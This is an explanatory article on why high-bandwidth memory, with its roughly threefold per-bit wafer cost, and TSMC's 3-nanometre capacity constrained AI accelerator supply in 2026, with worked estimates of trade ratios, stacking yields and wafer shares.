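# High-bandwidth memory as a second wafer bottleneck in the 2026 AI chip shortage

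## What an AI accelerator is built from and what was reported in March 2026

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is computer memory made of stacked chips and placed right beside a processor. The accelerators that train and run large AI models, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, depend on it. In 2026 the companies building AI data centres wanted more accelerators than the chip industry could make. On 12 March SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI and the chip industry, published *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), which attributed the shortfall to a lack of wafers for both the accelerators' processors and their memory. It reported that a bit of HBM takes roughly three times the factory capacity of a bit of ordinary memory, so making more memory for AI leaves much less for phones, PCs and ordinary servers.

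### From wafer to package

Chipmakers build chips on wafers, which are silicon discs 300 mm across. They measure factory capacity in wafer starts, the number of wafers that enter production in a month or a year. The factory prints many copies of a circuit on each wafer, then cuts the wafer into separate chips, or dies. The share of dies that work is called the yield, and engineers also use the term for memory stacks and finished packages.

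An accelerator is a package of many dies that come from two largely separate supply chains. Nvidia's Rubin, which the company listed as in full production by October 2026, is one example. Its processor consists of two logic dies, which calculate rather than store data. Nvidia describes them as reticle-limited, meaning each is about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure. Together they hold 336 billion transistors, and each measures around 800 mm², according to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet*. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips designed by other firms, manufactures them on N3, its family of 3-nanometre processes.

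A wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm², enough for 88 dies of that size if nothing went to waste. The usable number is lower because rectangular dies can't fill a circular wafer and some dies fail. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much of the world's chip components each accelerator designer uses, puts the number of usable accelerator dies per wafer in the dozens. Each Rubin uses two dies.

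The memory starts in different factories. Dynamic random-access memory, or DRAM, is the working memory of almost every computer. It keeps each bit in a cell with one transistor and one capacitor, which stores electric charge. For decades engineers made memory cheaper by shrinking these cells, but that progress has slowed sharply. *Memory Mania* (Patel, Wang and Xie, 2026) reports that DRAM density only about doubled over the past decade, compared with roughly a hundredfold increase per decade when the industry was moving fastest. Manufacturers that want to produce many more bits therefore increasingly need more wafers.

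Samsung and SK hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of the world's DRAM. Viterbi Conversations in Ethics' *DRAM Deficit* puts their combined market share at nearly 92%. There were about twenty significant suppliers in the mid-1990s, but repeated price crashes drove most of them out. The three companies mostly make commodity DRAM, the standard DDR5 and LPDDR5 used in servers, PCs and phones.

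To make HBM, the same companies start with specially designed DRAM dies and run vertical electrical connections, called through-silicon vias (TSVs), through them to carry signals up and down the stack. They then stack the dies on a base die, which links the stack to the processor, and bond everything together. SK hynix bonds all the layers in a single heating step, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix completes development of HBM4*.

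Rubin uses HBM4, the generation that arrived in 2026, in stacks of twelve DRAM dies ("12-high"). *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) lists eight stacks per GPU, so Rubin's maximum of 288 GB is 36 GB per stack and 3 GB per die. In March, Micron (2026) announced high-volume production of a 36 GB stack for Rubin. One Rubin package contains 2 logic dies, 96 DRAM dies and 8 base dies.

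The two supply chains overlap at the base die. SK hynix advertises an HBM4 base die made on TSMC's advanced logic lines, and Samsung (2026) uses a 4-nanometre logic die for the same purpose. All three memory makers said in February 2026 that they were mass-producing HBM4, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung formalizes first mass production and shipment of HBM4*.

TSMC's packaging method, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), places the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a piece of silicon with dense wiring that carries signals between them. The interposer sits on a package substrate. SemiAnalysis' *AI Capacity Constraints* describes the layout of an older Nvidia accelerator, the H100, which has an 814 mm² GPU die in the centre and six memory positions around it. In the common version, five positions hold working memory and the sixth holds a dummy die for structural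 support.

Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes the logic wafers about ten weeks before an accelerator ships, and that the logic dies and HBM enter the CoWoS packaging line about eight weeks before. Packaging can't begin until the memory is on hand, so a company with logic dies but no HBM can't produce accelerators. A failed packaging attempt can also ruin both the logic dies and the memory, even if they worked beforehand.

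### Why the memory has to be fast

Accelerator designers accept the cost and difficulty of HBM because of how language models generate text. Models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Ma and Patterson divide the work into two phases. During prefill, the accelerator processes the whole prompt at once, and its arithmetic speed is often the limit. During decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, and for each token it must fetch the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, from memory again.

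*Who Needs DRAM?* (2026) gives the example of a model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits each. The weights occupy 140 GB, and the accelerator reads all of them to generate a single token. Rubin's memory delivers up to 22 TB per second, so one pass over the weights takes at least 6.4 milliseconds. A single stream of text on one Rubin therefore cannot exceed about 157 tokens per second, however fast the logic dies calculate.

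Ordinary memory, such as DDR5, would be far slower. Dylan Patel, the founder and chief executive of SemiAnalysis, compared the two in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an interview from the day after the firm's report. An HBM4 stack has 2,048 data connections, each carrying about 10 gigabits per second, for a total of roughly 2.5 terabytes per second. It occupies 11 to 13 mm of the processor's edge. The same length of edge has room for a DDR5 connection 64 or 128 bits wide, which carries 64 to 128 gigabytes per second. Designers cannot just add more edge, because the largest die a lithography machine can print is 26 by 33 mm and the connections to other chips also need space. On these figures, if Nvidia replaced all eight of Rubin's stacks with DDR5, the 70-billion-weight model would generate between four and seven tokens per second.

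Patel's conclusion was that what counts is "bandwidth per wafer, not bits per wafer". On bits per wafer, commodity DRAM wins easily.

The example is a worst case in one respect, because operators usually batch requests so that one reading of the weights serves many users. Ma and Patterson note that batching makes decode less dependent on memory. But each user's conversation has its own key-value cache, a store of intermediate results from earlier tokens, which the accelerator must also reread. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), this rereading stays limited by bandwidth at any batch size, and with long conversations the caches can become larger than the weights. *BOOST* (2026) puts the weights of DeepSeek R1, a large Chinese model, at 670 GB and its cache at 1 GB per user for a conversation of about 32,000 tokens. The weights alone would fill more than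 two Rubins, and the caches for 670 such users would need as much memory again.

Extra memory bandwidth does not always make a model run faster. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured models of 7 to 8 billion weights serving one user at a time. Nvidia's small L4 chip reached about 81% of its peak memory bandwidth, while the much faster H100 reached only 27%. This matters for robots and on-device assistants, but probably less for the large models, shared among many users, that account for the rush to buy accelerators.

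### The report of 12 March 2026

Chiam and colleagues wrote that SemiAnalysis had asked every specialist AI cloud company it knew for a small cluster of accelerators and found everything already taken. They also wrote that large technology companies would have spent even more than they planned if the silicon had been available.

They called TSMC's capacity for N3 wafers "one of, if not the, biggest constraints". The main accelerator families of Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD were all on N3 or moving to it in 2026, and TSMC did not have enough cleanroom, the dust-free factory space it needs before it can install chipmaking tools. They ranked memory as the next biggest constraint. They described CoWoS packaging, a well-known bottleneck in earlier years, as "tight but easing", partly because TSMC had no reason to build packaging lines for logic wafers it could not supply. Accelerator designers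 could also turn to outside packaging firms such as ASE and Amkor, or to a rival method from Intel.

Chiam and colleagues wrote that the industry lacked both logic and memory, but they ranked memory as the second constraint because customers would quickly need to find more HBM if logic capacity became available. Their report leaves open whether more HBM alone would have produced any more accelerators in 2026.

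Chiam and colleagues wrote that, per bit, HBM "consumes roughly three times more wafer capacity than commodity DRAM", meaning three times as much, which is how the rest of the industry states the figure. They expected the gap to approach four times with HBM4 and to grow again with its successor, HBM4E. Memory makers call this the trade ratio, which is the wafer capacity that one bit of HBM needs divided by the capacity that one bit of DDR5 needs. It is high mainly because HBM dies are larger for the same number of bits and because stacking lowers the yield.

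### How "per bit" went missing

The technology news site The Decoder summarised the report within a day in *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. A box of key points at the top correctly gave the ratio per bit, but the body of the article omitted "per bit" and described HBM as consuming roughly three times more wafer capacity than standard DRAM. Another version of the page has no box, so its readers don't see the qualification.

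The shorter sentence is badly wrong if read literally, because it would mean that HBM takes three times the total wafer capacity of standard DRAM, or 75% of the world's DRAM wafers. Chiam and colleagues equate one quantity of memory with both about 7% of all DRAM demand in 2026 and nearly 80% of HBM demand, which implies that HBM makes up about 9% of DRAM bits. If each HBM bit takes three times the wafer capacity of a standard DRAM bit, HBM would use between a fifth and a quarter of the wafers.

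The threefold ratio applies to bits, not wafers. Each wafer that goes to HBM is one fewer for DDR5, so moving 100,000 to 120,000 wafer starts a month to HBM removes 100,000 to 120,000 wafers of conventional output. SiliconANGLE (2026), writing in February before the SemiAnalysis report came out, mistakenly applied the ratio to wafers and put the loss at the equivalent of 300,000 to 350,000. If a wafer holds 300 units of data as DDR5, it holds about 100 as HBM. Switching it gives up 300 units of DDR5 for about 100 of HBM, so a memory maker that wants 300 units of HBM has to switch three wafers.

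The distinction also changes how much a slump in phones and PCs could ease the shortage. Chiam and colleagues calculated that a 25% fall in consumer device shipments would free memory equal to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand, counting each bit of commodity DRAM as one bit of HBM. If memory makers used the freed wafers to make HBM, they would get about a third as many bits, enough for roughly 27% of HBM demand. This assumes that they could convert the production lines.

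### A research firm's model

The report is an estimate from outside the companies concerned. SemiAnalysis sells models of chip supply and demand, built up from equipment, wafer starts and packaging orders, along with consulting for "the people deploying capital". Most of the charts in the March report are attributed to the firm's own foundry, accelerator and memory models. The sections on logic, memory and packaging were free to read, while those on data centres and power were for paying subscribers. Most of the inputs behind the argument about silicon are not public, so readers cannot rebuild the numbers. Outside checks are also useful because a firm that sells forecasts to investors has something to gain from a dramatic shortage.

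Epoch AI's estimates provide a fairly good check on SemiAnalysis's figures for logic. Epoch AI used a different method to estimate TSMC's 3-nanometre output for 2025, dividing the revenue TSMC publishes for each process by an assumed price per wafer. Its figures were 4% to 13% higher than SemiAnalysis's in each quarter, which is close for two estimates of an unpublished quantity. The comparison is less useful for memory because Epoch AI measures HBM supply in dollars, not wafers.

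*The Critical Role of High-Bandwidth Memory in Next-Gen AI Datacentre Networking* (2026), published by the research firm TechInsights five weeks before the SemiAnalysis report, supports the trade ratio. It says HBM takes roughly three to four times as many wafers per bit as DDR5. Both firms follow the same three manufacturers and may be relying on the same original figure, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate measurements would be. The March report's statements about late 2026 and 2027, including the rise of the ratio towards four, were forecasts.

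## Why a gigabyte of HBM takes about three times the wafer area

In terms of output per wafer, the trade ratio is:

trade ratio = good DDR5 bits per wafer ÷ good HBM bits per wafer

Good bits are those in products that work. Their number depends on how much silicon each bit needs and on how much of the output passes its tests, so the ratio has an area factor and a yield factor:

trade ratio = (HBM area per bit ÷ DDR5 area per bit) × (DDR5 yield ÷ HBM yield)

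The HBM yield covers everything up to the finished stack, because a stack that fails its last test wastes all the silicon in it.

Micron told investors that an HBM3E die was roughly twice the size of a DDR5 die with the same capacity (*Fiscal Q4 2023 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks*, 2023), which makes the area factor about two. If the trade ratio is three, the yield factor must be about 1.5, so HBM's yield would be about two-thirds of DDR5's.

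### Larger dies for the same number of bits

Raghu Sreeramaneni, who works on HBM design at Micron, discussed the extra area on 23 August 2026 at Hot Chips, an annual chip design conference. An HBM4 die has 256 banks, compared with 32 in a DDR5 die, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron warns HBM wafer penalty is widening with every generation* (2026). A bank is a block of memory cells that can handle requests at the same time as other banks, and HBM reaches its bandwidth by running many of them in parallel. HBM3E had 128 banks per die, according to ServeTheHome's live report of the talk, *Micron Evolving Memory Architectures for AI at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

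Each HBM4 die in Nvidia's Rubin holds 3 GB (24 gigabits), or 96 megabits per bank. A DDR5 die of the same capacity would have 768 megabits per bank. Every bank needs its own circuits to select a row of cells and detect the tiny charges in them. Those circuits store no data, so a die with more, smaller banks has less room for cells.

HBM's wide interface also takes up die area. An HBM3E stack has 1,024 data connections to the processor and an HBM4 stack has 2,048, and the dies inside need wiring to match. Shilov (2024), in *Micron Sells Out Entire HBM3E Supply for 2024, Most of 2025*, says an HBM die is bigger than a DDR5 chip because of this wide interface. Banks that run at the same time draw more current, which requires more power wiring. The TSVs take up further space because memory cells can't be placed where a vertical connection passes through the silicon. Dies low in the stack carry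 power and signals for the dies above them as well as their own.

GDDR7, the memory on graphics cards, gives a rough idea of how much extra wafer capacity speed requires without stacking. A gigabyte of it takes 1.7 times the capacity of a gigabyte of standard DRAM, according to the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times, as reported in TrendForce's *AI Reportedly to Consume 20% of Global DRAM Wafer Capacity in 2026* (2025). GDDR7 has no TSVs and far fewer connections than HBM, so it is plausible that an HBM die needs about twice the area of standard DRAM per gigabyte.

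The Hot Chips figures can also be used to estimate the die's size. Sreeramaneni described a package with two GPUs and eight 12-high HBM4 stacks in which memory accounts for about 90% of the silicon, more than eight times the area of the GPUs, according to TrendForce's *Micron Warns AI Memory Wall Worsens* (2026). If the GPU dies measure about 800 mm² each, as Rubin's do, the memory covers roughly 12,800 mm². Divided among 96 DRAM dies and 8 base dies, that is about 123 mm² per die. A DDR5 die with the same capacity would measure about 60 mm² if Micron's factor of two still held for HBM4.

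The base die adds to a memory maker's wafer use when the company makes it in its own factories, as Micron does for HBM4, according to MarketBeat's *Micron Technology Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). If the base die is as large as the DRAM dies above it, it adds 12.5% to the silicon in an 8-high stack and about 8% in a 12-high one. TSMC makes SK hynix's HBM4 base dies, so they use logic wafers instead of SK hynix's DRAM wafers. The same stack can therefore have a slightly different trade ratio at different companies.

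### What stacking loses

Unlike a DDR5 die, which can go straight into a package, a working HBM die must first be stacked with others, and a fault in one layer can ruin the whole stack. If each layer succeeds with probability y, and failures are independent, a stack of n dies works with probability y^n. At 99% per layer, 92% of 8-high stacks and 89% of 12-high stacks work. At 95%, the figures are 66% and 54%.

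The table combines these losses with Micron's factor of two for die size. It leaves out the base die and assumes that HBM and DDR5 dies have the same yield before stacking.

| Success per layer | Working 8-high stacks | Trade ratio, 8-high | Working 12-high stacks | Trade ratio, 12-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 2.2 | 89% | 2.3 |
| 98% | 85% | 2.4 | 78% | 2.5 |
| 97% | 78% | 2.6 | 69% | 2.9 |
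| 95% | 66% | 3.0 | 54% | 3.7 |

A success rate of 95% per layer reproduces the threefold ratio for an 8-high stack, the kind Micron was selling when it first gave that figure. If nothing else changed, moving to 12-high would raise the ratio to 3.7. To keep it at three, Micron would have to raise the success rate to about 96.7%, cutting failures per layer by a third. An improvement of that size is quite possible as a factory gains experience. Otto (2026), in *Micron*, reports that the company's HBM4 yields were improving faster than it had expected in May 2026.

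The true rate per layer is probably better than 95%, because stacking need not account for the whole yield factor. A random defect spoils more silicon on a larger die, so HBM dies should have a lower yield even before stacking. Counting the base die also raises the area factor for an 8-high stack from 2 to 2.25. A ratio of three would then require a stack yield of only 75%, or 96.5% per layer.

The formula y^n is a simplification, because some losses may not grow with stack height as it predicts. SK hynix bonds all the layers in a single heating step, and a fault in that step could destroy an 8-high stack as easily as a 12-high one.

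### How Micron's figure became three to one

In September 2023, before it cited a ratio of three, Micron gave only one figure, the doubled die size, but added that HBM also needed a logic die and a complicated stack that reduced yields. That December, its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, combined these factors and said that HBM took "more than 2x the wafer supply" of DDR5 for the same number of bits, according to a MarketBeat transcript.

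Micron gave the threefold figure on 20 March 2024 in its *Fiscal Q2 2024 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2024). It said that across the industry, HBM3E took about three times the wafer supply of DDR5 to produce the same number of bits "in the same technology node", meaning the same generation of manufacturing process. It expected a higher ratio for HBM4. According to Insider Monkey's transcript of the call, Mehrotra told an analyst both "three times" and "nearly three times", then described a "trade ratio of three to one" that was common across the industry.

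Micron did not explain why it changed its figure from "more than 2x" to three within three months. The two statements are compatible, and the company was just starting volume production of HBM3E, so it may have had better information about yields by March.

The ratio has changed little since. Micron repeated it in June 2024, and on 17 December 2025 Mehrotra cited "the 3:1 trade ratio with DDR5" and said it "only increases with future generations of HBM". In February 2026, according to MarketBeat's *Micron Technology Says AI Memory Demand Still Outstrips Supply Through 2026*, chief financial officer Mark Murphy said the ratio had historically been around three to one for HBM3 and was rising through HBM4, HBM4E and HBM5. Manish Bhatia, Micron's head of operations, said in May that HBM took more than three times the wafer capacity per bit.

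At Hot Chips in August, Sreeramaneni again put the overhead at about three times. Asked whether newer parts were narrowing the gap, he said it was "definitely not getting better". But according to ServeTheHome, his slide compared DDR5 with HBM3E, the same generation Micron had used in March 2024. In these statements, Micron repeatedly said the overhead would be higher for HBM4 but never gave a number.

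Micron knows its own dies and yields better than any outside analyst. It also had a reason to stress the ratio, because it was telling investors that HBM would keep the rest of the memory market short of supply. In its *Fiscal Q3 2024 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (June 2024), Micron said this tightness would help bring about "considerable improvements in profitability". This does not make the figure wrong, but a rounded number from an earnings call is weaker evidence than published die sizes and yields would be.

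### Why HBM4 pushes the ratio towards four

Several changes could explain why Chiam and colleagues forecast a ratio of nearly four for HBM4. The number of banks on each die and the number of connections on each stack both doubled from HBM3E. Some accelerators, including Amazon's Trainium3 and a version of Google's next TPU, are also moving from 8-high to 12-high stacks. Nvidia and other customers want each HBM4 connection to carry about 11 gigabits per second, which Chiam and colleagues say is difficult to achieve at acceptable yields. A stack that works only at a lower speed counts as a loss if the customer won't accept it.

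Another cause is that ordinary DRAM can move to a denser process before HBM does. Micron makes its HBM4 on a process called 1-beta and will use the newer 1-gamma only for HBM4E, according to TrendForce's *Micron More Upbeat on Outlook, Reportedly Sets 2027 HBM4E Ramp with TSMC* (2026). It is moving its ordinary DRAM to 1-gamma sooner, and expected that process to supply most of its bits in the second half of 2026. 1-gamma fits 30% more bits into the same area, according to *Q3-25 Earnings Release and Analyst Call* (2025), a set of notes on Micron's results. If HBM on 1-beta takes three times the wafer area of DDR5 on 1-beta, it takes about 3.9 times the area of DDR5 on 1-gamma, before counting any change in HBM itself.

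There are two reasonable ways to measure the ratio. Comparing both products on the same process, as Micron did in 2024, shows how much extra wafer area HBM's design requires. Estimating how much DDR5 the world gives up for HBM4 in 2026 instead requires a comparison with the DDR5 that the factory would otherwise make, which at Micron is increasingly the denser kind. The result may differ at Samsung and SK hynix, which have their own processes and schedules.

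The distinction makes the forecast for HBM4E less certain. Bhatia and SemiAnalysis both expect the ratio to keep rising. But when Micron moves HBM to 1-gamma in 2027, its HBM will no longer use an older process than its DDR5, at least until DDR5 moves on again. A same-process ratio of 3.5 for HBM4E, for example, would be higher than HBM3E's three but lower than the 3.9 calculated above. Micron also plans to have TSMC make the base dies for HBM4E, which will free a little of its own capacity.

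Taller stacks would instead raise the ratio. With 96.7% success per layer, going from 12-high to 16-high would lower the stack yield from 67% to 58% and raise the ratio from 3.0 to 3.4, and a 20-high stack would raise it to 3.9. According to iTiger's *Custom Architectures and Vertical Stacking Take Center Stage as HBM Evolution Accelerates*, Micron considers 16 layers feasible but sees unsolved problems at 20 with TSV density, heat, mechanical strength and yield. Heat is hard to remove because the lowest layers produce the most of it and the cooling is at the top.

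Micron could reduce the ratio by making slower HBM with fewer banks and connections. Sreeramaneni said closing the gap would reduce performance, which the company would not accept. Its customers are also pushing for more speed. By Micron's figures, accelerators' computing performance roughly triples every two years, while HBM bandwidth less than doubles.

### What other estimates count

TechInsights' February 2026 range of three to four times fits a year in which factories were making both HBM3E and HBM4. In April, TechInsights' *The DRAM Supply Gap That Years of Spending Cannot Close* (2026) gave a single figure of three times the wafer area but left out "per bit", the same omission that made The Decoder's summary misleading.

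Commercial Times reported in December 2025 that a gigabyte of HBM takes four times the wafer area of a gigabyte of standard DRAM. The article does not name an HBM generation or a manufacturing process, or explain how it treats yield. Four is a reasonable figure for HBM4 compared with the newest DDR5, but it would contradict Micron's figure if it were an estimate for HBM3E made on the same process as the standard DRAM.

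The most detailed outside estimate is much lower. An analysis by the research firm TrendForce, republished by TechPowerUp and dating from when HBM orders for 2024 were building up, estimated that an HBM die was 35% to 45% larger than a DDR5 die of the same process and capacity, and that HBM's yield was 20% to 30% lower. Dividing relative die size by relative yield gives about 1.7 times the wafer area per gigabyte at the low end of both ranges (1.35 ÷ 0.8) and about 2.1 times at the high end (1.45 ÷ 0.7).

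TrendForce and Micron are fairly close on yield. The 30% loss at the upper end of TrendForce's range is almost the one-third loss implied by Micron's figures. They disagree mostly about the size of the HBM die, which TrendForce puts at about 1.4 times that of its DDR5 equivalent and Micron puts at twice. Die size should be easier to settle, because anyone who opens a stack can measure it, whereas manufacturers keep their yields secret.

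Some of the difference could also come from processing time. According to TrendForce, HBM takes one and a half to two months longer to produce than DDR5, including the work on the TSVs. Extra steps occupy tools and floor space. Micron said in 2023 that the additional steps in its newest memory processes reduced the number of wafers its factories could handle. A manufacturer that counts lost factory capacity might therefore get a higher ratio than an analyst who compares only area and yield. It is unclear from Micron's statements whether its figure includes this lost capacity.

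The best-supported ratio for HBM3E is still about three, because it comes from a manufacturer that has repeated it for more than two years. For the mix of products made in 2026, a ratio from three to four is defensible.

### HBM's share of DRAM wafers

The ratio converts HBM's share of bits into its share of wafers. If b is HBM's share of DRAM bits and R is the trade ratio, then:

HBM's share of wafers = R × b ÷ (R × b + 1 − b)

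In Chiam and colleagues' figures for 2026, HBM's share of DRAM bit demand, b, is about 8.75%. If a gigabyte of HBM takes three times the wafer area of other DRAM, HBM takes about 22% of DRAM wafers. A ratio of four gives 28%, and TrendForce's older breakdown would give 14% to 17%. These are shares of demand, and they match shares of production only if suppliers fall short on HBM and other DRAM to a similar degree.

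By the same arithmetic, if manufacturers used every HBM wafer for DDR5, total DRAM output would be about 18% higher in bits at a ratio of three, and 26% higher at a ratio of four. The estimate of how much memory supply phone and PC buyers lose to HBM in 2026 therefore varies by about 8% of the world's current output, depending on the ratio.

Commercial Times' estimate that AI would use nearly 20% of DRAM capacity in 2026 is close to the 22% but only weakly supports it, because the two calculations have little in common. The newspaper estimated that AI would need 3 exabytes (3 billion gigabytes) of fast memory, based on the needs of services such as ChatGPT and Gemini, doubled for redundancy and safety margins. Against a total of 40 exabytes, that is 7.5% of bits. If all of it were HBM at a ratio of four, it would use the equivalent of 30% of capacity. For the result to be 20%, more than half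 of the 3 exabytes would have to be GDDR7, which has a lower ratio of 1.7.

That would leave about 1.3 exabytes of HBM. Chiam and colleagues' figures imply about 4.3 exabytes, more than three times as much. The percentages are still close because Commercial Times combined a smaller amount of HBM with a higher ratio and added another kind of memory.

The 22% figure also can't confirm the ratio of three, because the calculation assumes that ratio. Testing it properly would require the number of wafers that Samsung, SK hynix and Micron start for HBM and the number of HBM bits they ship.

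### Silicon per unit of bandwidth

The trade ratio measures capacity, not speed. By Micron's figures, one HBM3E die can supply 256 GB per second, 32 times as much as a DDR5 die, which supplies about 8 GB per second. If the HBM die uses three times the wafer capacity, a wafer of HBM still provides nearly eleven times as much bandwidth as a wafer of DDR5.

The DDR5 figure is consistent with the bandwidth of real modules. Eight such dies on a module would supply 64 GB per second, and Naji's *Total Recall* gives a range of 50 to 100 GB per second for a DDR5 module.

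The HBM figure is too high for a finished stack. Micron's *Now shipping with NVIDIA H200 Tensor Core GPUs* (2024) lists a bandwidth of a little over 1.2 TB per second for both the 8-high and 12-high versions of HBM3E. Five dies at 256 GB per second could supply that bandwidth, so further dies add only capacity. On average, each die contributes about 150 GB per second in the 8-high stack and 100 in the 12-high stack. At a trade ratio of three, HBM3E's advantage in bandwidth per wafer falls to about six times for the 8-high stack and four times for the 12-high stack.

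HBM4's wider connection makes up much of the difference. Micron's samples exceeded 2.8 TB per second per stack, according to Futurum Group's *Micron Q4 FY 2025 Earnings Top Estimates on DRAM and HBM Strength*. Rubin's 22 TB per second is spread across 96 DRAM dies, so each die supplies about 229 GB per second, 29 times as much as a DDR5 die. Even at a trade ratio of four, HBM4 provides seven times as much bandwidth per wafer as DDR5.

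Nvidia would need about 2,750 DDR5 dies to match Rubin's memory bandwidth. At 3 GB each, they would hold more than 8 TB, nearly 29 times Rubin's actual memory, and most of them would be there only for their connections. If the trade ratio is four, Rubin's 96 HBM4 dies use as much wafer capacity as 384 of those DDR5 dies, so the DDR5 version would take about seven times as much silicon, even if Nvidia could find room to connect it. With 16-gigabit DDR5 dies, a common size, it would take a little under five times as much.

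Whether HBM wastes silicon therefore depends on what the memory is used for. A PC maker gets no benefit from HBM's speed and loses three or four bits of DDR5 for every bit of HBM that a factory makes instead. An accelerator designer who needs 22 TB per second would use far more wafers to reach that bandwidth with DDR5.

HBM makes less sense for data that an AI system must keep but seldom reads, such as the cache of a conversation whose user has been away for an hour. This data needs capacity but very little bandwidth, so storing a gigabyte of it in HBM wastes wafer area that could have made two or three gigabytes of DDR5. In February 2026 Murphy described systems that sort data this way, keeping what the processor uses constantly in HBM, what it needs less often in low-power DRAM and the rest on solid-state drives.

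## The shortage of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers

TSMC began selling chips made on N3 in 2023, and for the first few years most demand came from phones and PCs. Apple used the process for iPhone and Mac processors, Qualcomm and MediaTek for phone chips, and Intel for PC processors. The first version had yield problems and cost too much for the density it offered, according to Chiam and colleagues. A cheaper version, N3E, attracted more customers. It needs far fewer layers of extreme ultraviolet lithography, the most expensive way of printing circuits.

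Most AI accelerators moved to N3 later. Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation before Rubin, uses a version of TSMC's older 5-nanometre process (N5). AMD's MI350X was an early N3 accelerator, and Google was producing its TPU v7 on N3 in 2025. In 2026 Nvidia began increasing output of Rubin, which uses N3, and Amazon started N3 wafers for Trainium3 early in the year for a big rise in output in the second half. Google greatly increased its TPU volumes and began moving to TPU v8, which also uses N3. AMD's MI400 uses the newer 2-nanometre process (N2) for its compute dies but N3 for other dies in the package.

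Accelerators need other N3 chips around them. Rubin racks contain Nvidia's Vera host processors and the NVLink 6 switches that connect the GPUs, and both use N3. Newer data-centre network switches, such as Tomahawk 6 and Spectrum 6, and the signal-processing chips in Rubin's optical links also use it.

TSMC had not built enough factories, or fabs, to meet demand. In January, on its *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC reported capital spending of $167 billion over the previous five years, including $101 billion in the last three. That leaves about $66 billion for 2021 and 2022, or $33 billion a year. Spending then fell to about $30 billion in 2023 and $29.8 billion in 2024, the first two full years after the launch of ChatGPT. It didn't pass its earlier peak until 2025, when it reached $40.9 billion. A fab takes two to three years to build, so fabs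 begun in 2023 or early 2024 could have been producing N3 wafers in 2026.

TSMC had reason to be careful, because it pays for the fabs and would be left with them if demand fell. C.C. Wei, its chairman and chief executive, said in January that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real and had spent months questioning cloud companies. They told him that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck and that he should not worry about their power supply. Their answer supports SemiAnalysis's account, although customers who want more chips have a strong incentive to say that silicon is the bottleneck.

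### How much of N3 goes to AI

Chiam and colleagues estimated that accelerators, their host processors and network chips would take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026. Phones and other processors would take the rest. They expected AI's share to rise to 86% in 2027.

The estimates also imply a minimum for total N3 output. Chiam and colleagues estimate that phone chips will account for 437,000 wafer starts in 2026. If phones and other processors together make up about 41% of output, N3 must produce at least 1.07 million wafers that year, or around 90,000 a month. AI's share would then be at least 630,000 wafers.

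If total output stayed the same in 2027, a rise in AI's share from 59% to 86% would give AI about 46% more wafers and everyone else about two-thirds fewer. TSMC is adding capacity, so AI's increase should be larger. Some of the decline in phone wafers is voluntary, because phone designers were already planning to move their best chips to N2, and the shortage gave them another reason to do it quickly.

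Chiam and colleagues described TSMC as a "kingmaker" that gave AI customers clear priority over consumer electronics. AI chips are larger and need more complicated packaging, so they bring in more money, and their buyers can commit to several years of orders. On the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in April, Wei denied favouring some customers over others. Phones' share of TSMC's revenue fell from 32% in the last quarter of 2025 to 21% in the third quarter of 2026. That fits SemiAnalysis's account, but the share would also have fallen if TSMC had treated all customers equally and AI companies had ordered more.

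Price does less to decide who gets the wafers than it would in an ordinary market. On TSMC's July earnings call, Wei said that the company does not suddenly multiply its prices, because its customers would not survive it, and that it was working with them to balance wafers among CPUs, GPUs and other accelerators (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). CPUs had become a major competing use for these wafers because AI agents run a lot of ordinary software alongside the model. By October, demand for CPUs far exceeded what TSMC could supply, according to 东方财富网's *台积电：预计Q4需求持续强劲 AI智能体的CPU需求远超目前供应能力* (2026).

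### How a fab can run above 100%

Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to use more than 100% of its N3 capacity in the second half of 2026. This is possible because nominal capacity is based on the expected downtime for each tool and the expected work on each wafer, and TSMC can reduce both.

A wafer passes through the same kinds of tools many times as the fab builds up its layers, and the busiest tools limit how many wafers the fab can process. TSMC can send some of the less demanding layers to fabs built for older processes, which frees the N3 tools for other wafers. If it moves 5% of the work on each wafer elsewhere and gets 2% more working time out of its tools, the N3 fab can process 1.02 ÷ 0.95, or about 107%, of its nominal number of wafers. The 2% is realistic, since Wei said in January that TSMC's own use of AI had raised productivity by 1% or 2%.

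TSMC also converts N5 tools to make N3 wafers. This raises N3's nominal capacity but leaves fewer tools for N5, the process that Blackwell uses. Chiam and colleagues expected Nvidia to ship more Blackwells than Rubins in 2026, so TSMC could not convert many N5 tools without reducing the supply of Blackwells.

TSMC's published revenue suggests that these measures produced many extra wafers. N3 made up 28% of wafer revenue in the last quarter of 2025, when total revenue was $33.7 billion. In the third quarter of 2026 it made up 33%, and total revenue was $46.7 billion, according to the Chinese transcript of TSMC's October call in *台积电法说会* (张, 2026). If wafers made up the same share of total revenue in both quarters, N3 revenue rose by more than 60% in nine months. N5 revenue rose by about 11% over the same period, so the conversions had not yet caused it to fall overall.

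Some of the N3 increase may come from higher prices, a more expensive mix of wafers or stock TSMC had built up earlier. Even so, N3 supply was probably growing quickly in 2026, and the shortage persisted because demand grew faster.

### Cleanroom first, then tools

To add much more capacity, TSMC needs new cleanroom space. After installing the tools, it has to adjust hundreds of production steps before a new fab reaches full output. TSMC said in April that this ramp-up takes one to two years, on top of two to three years of construction.

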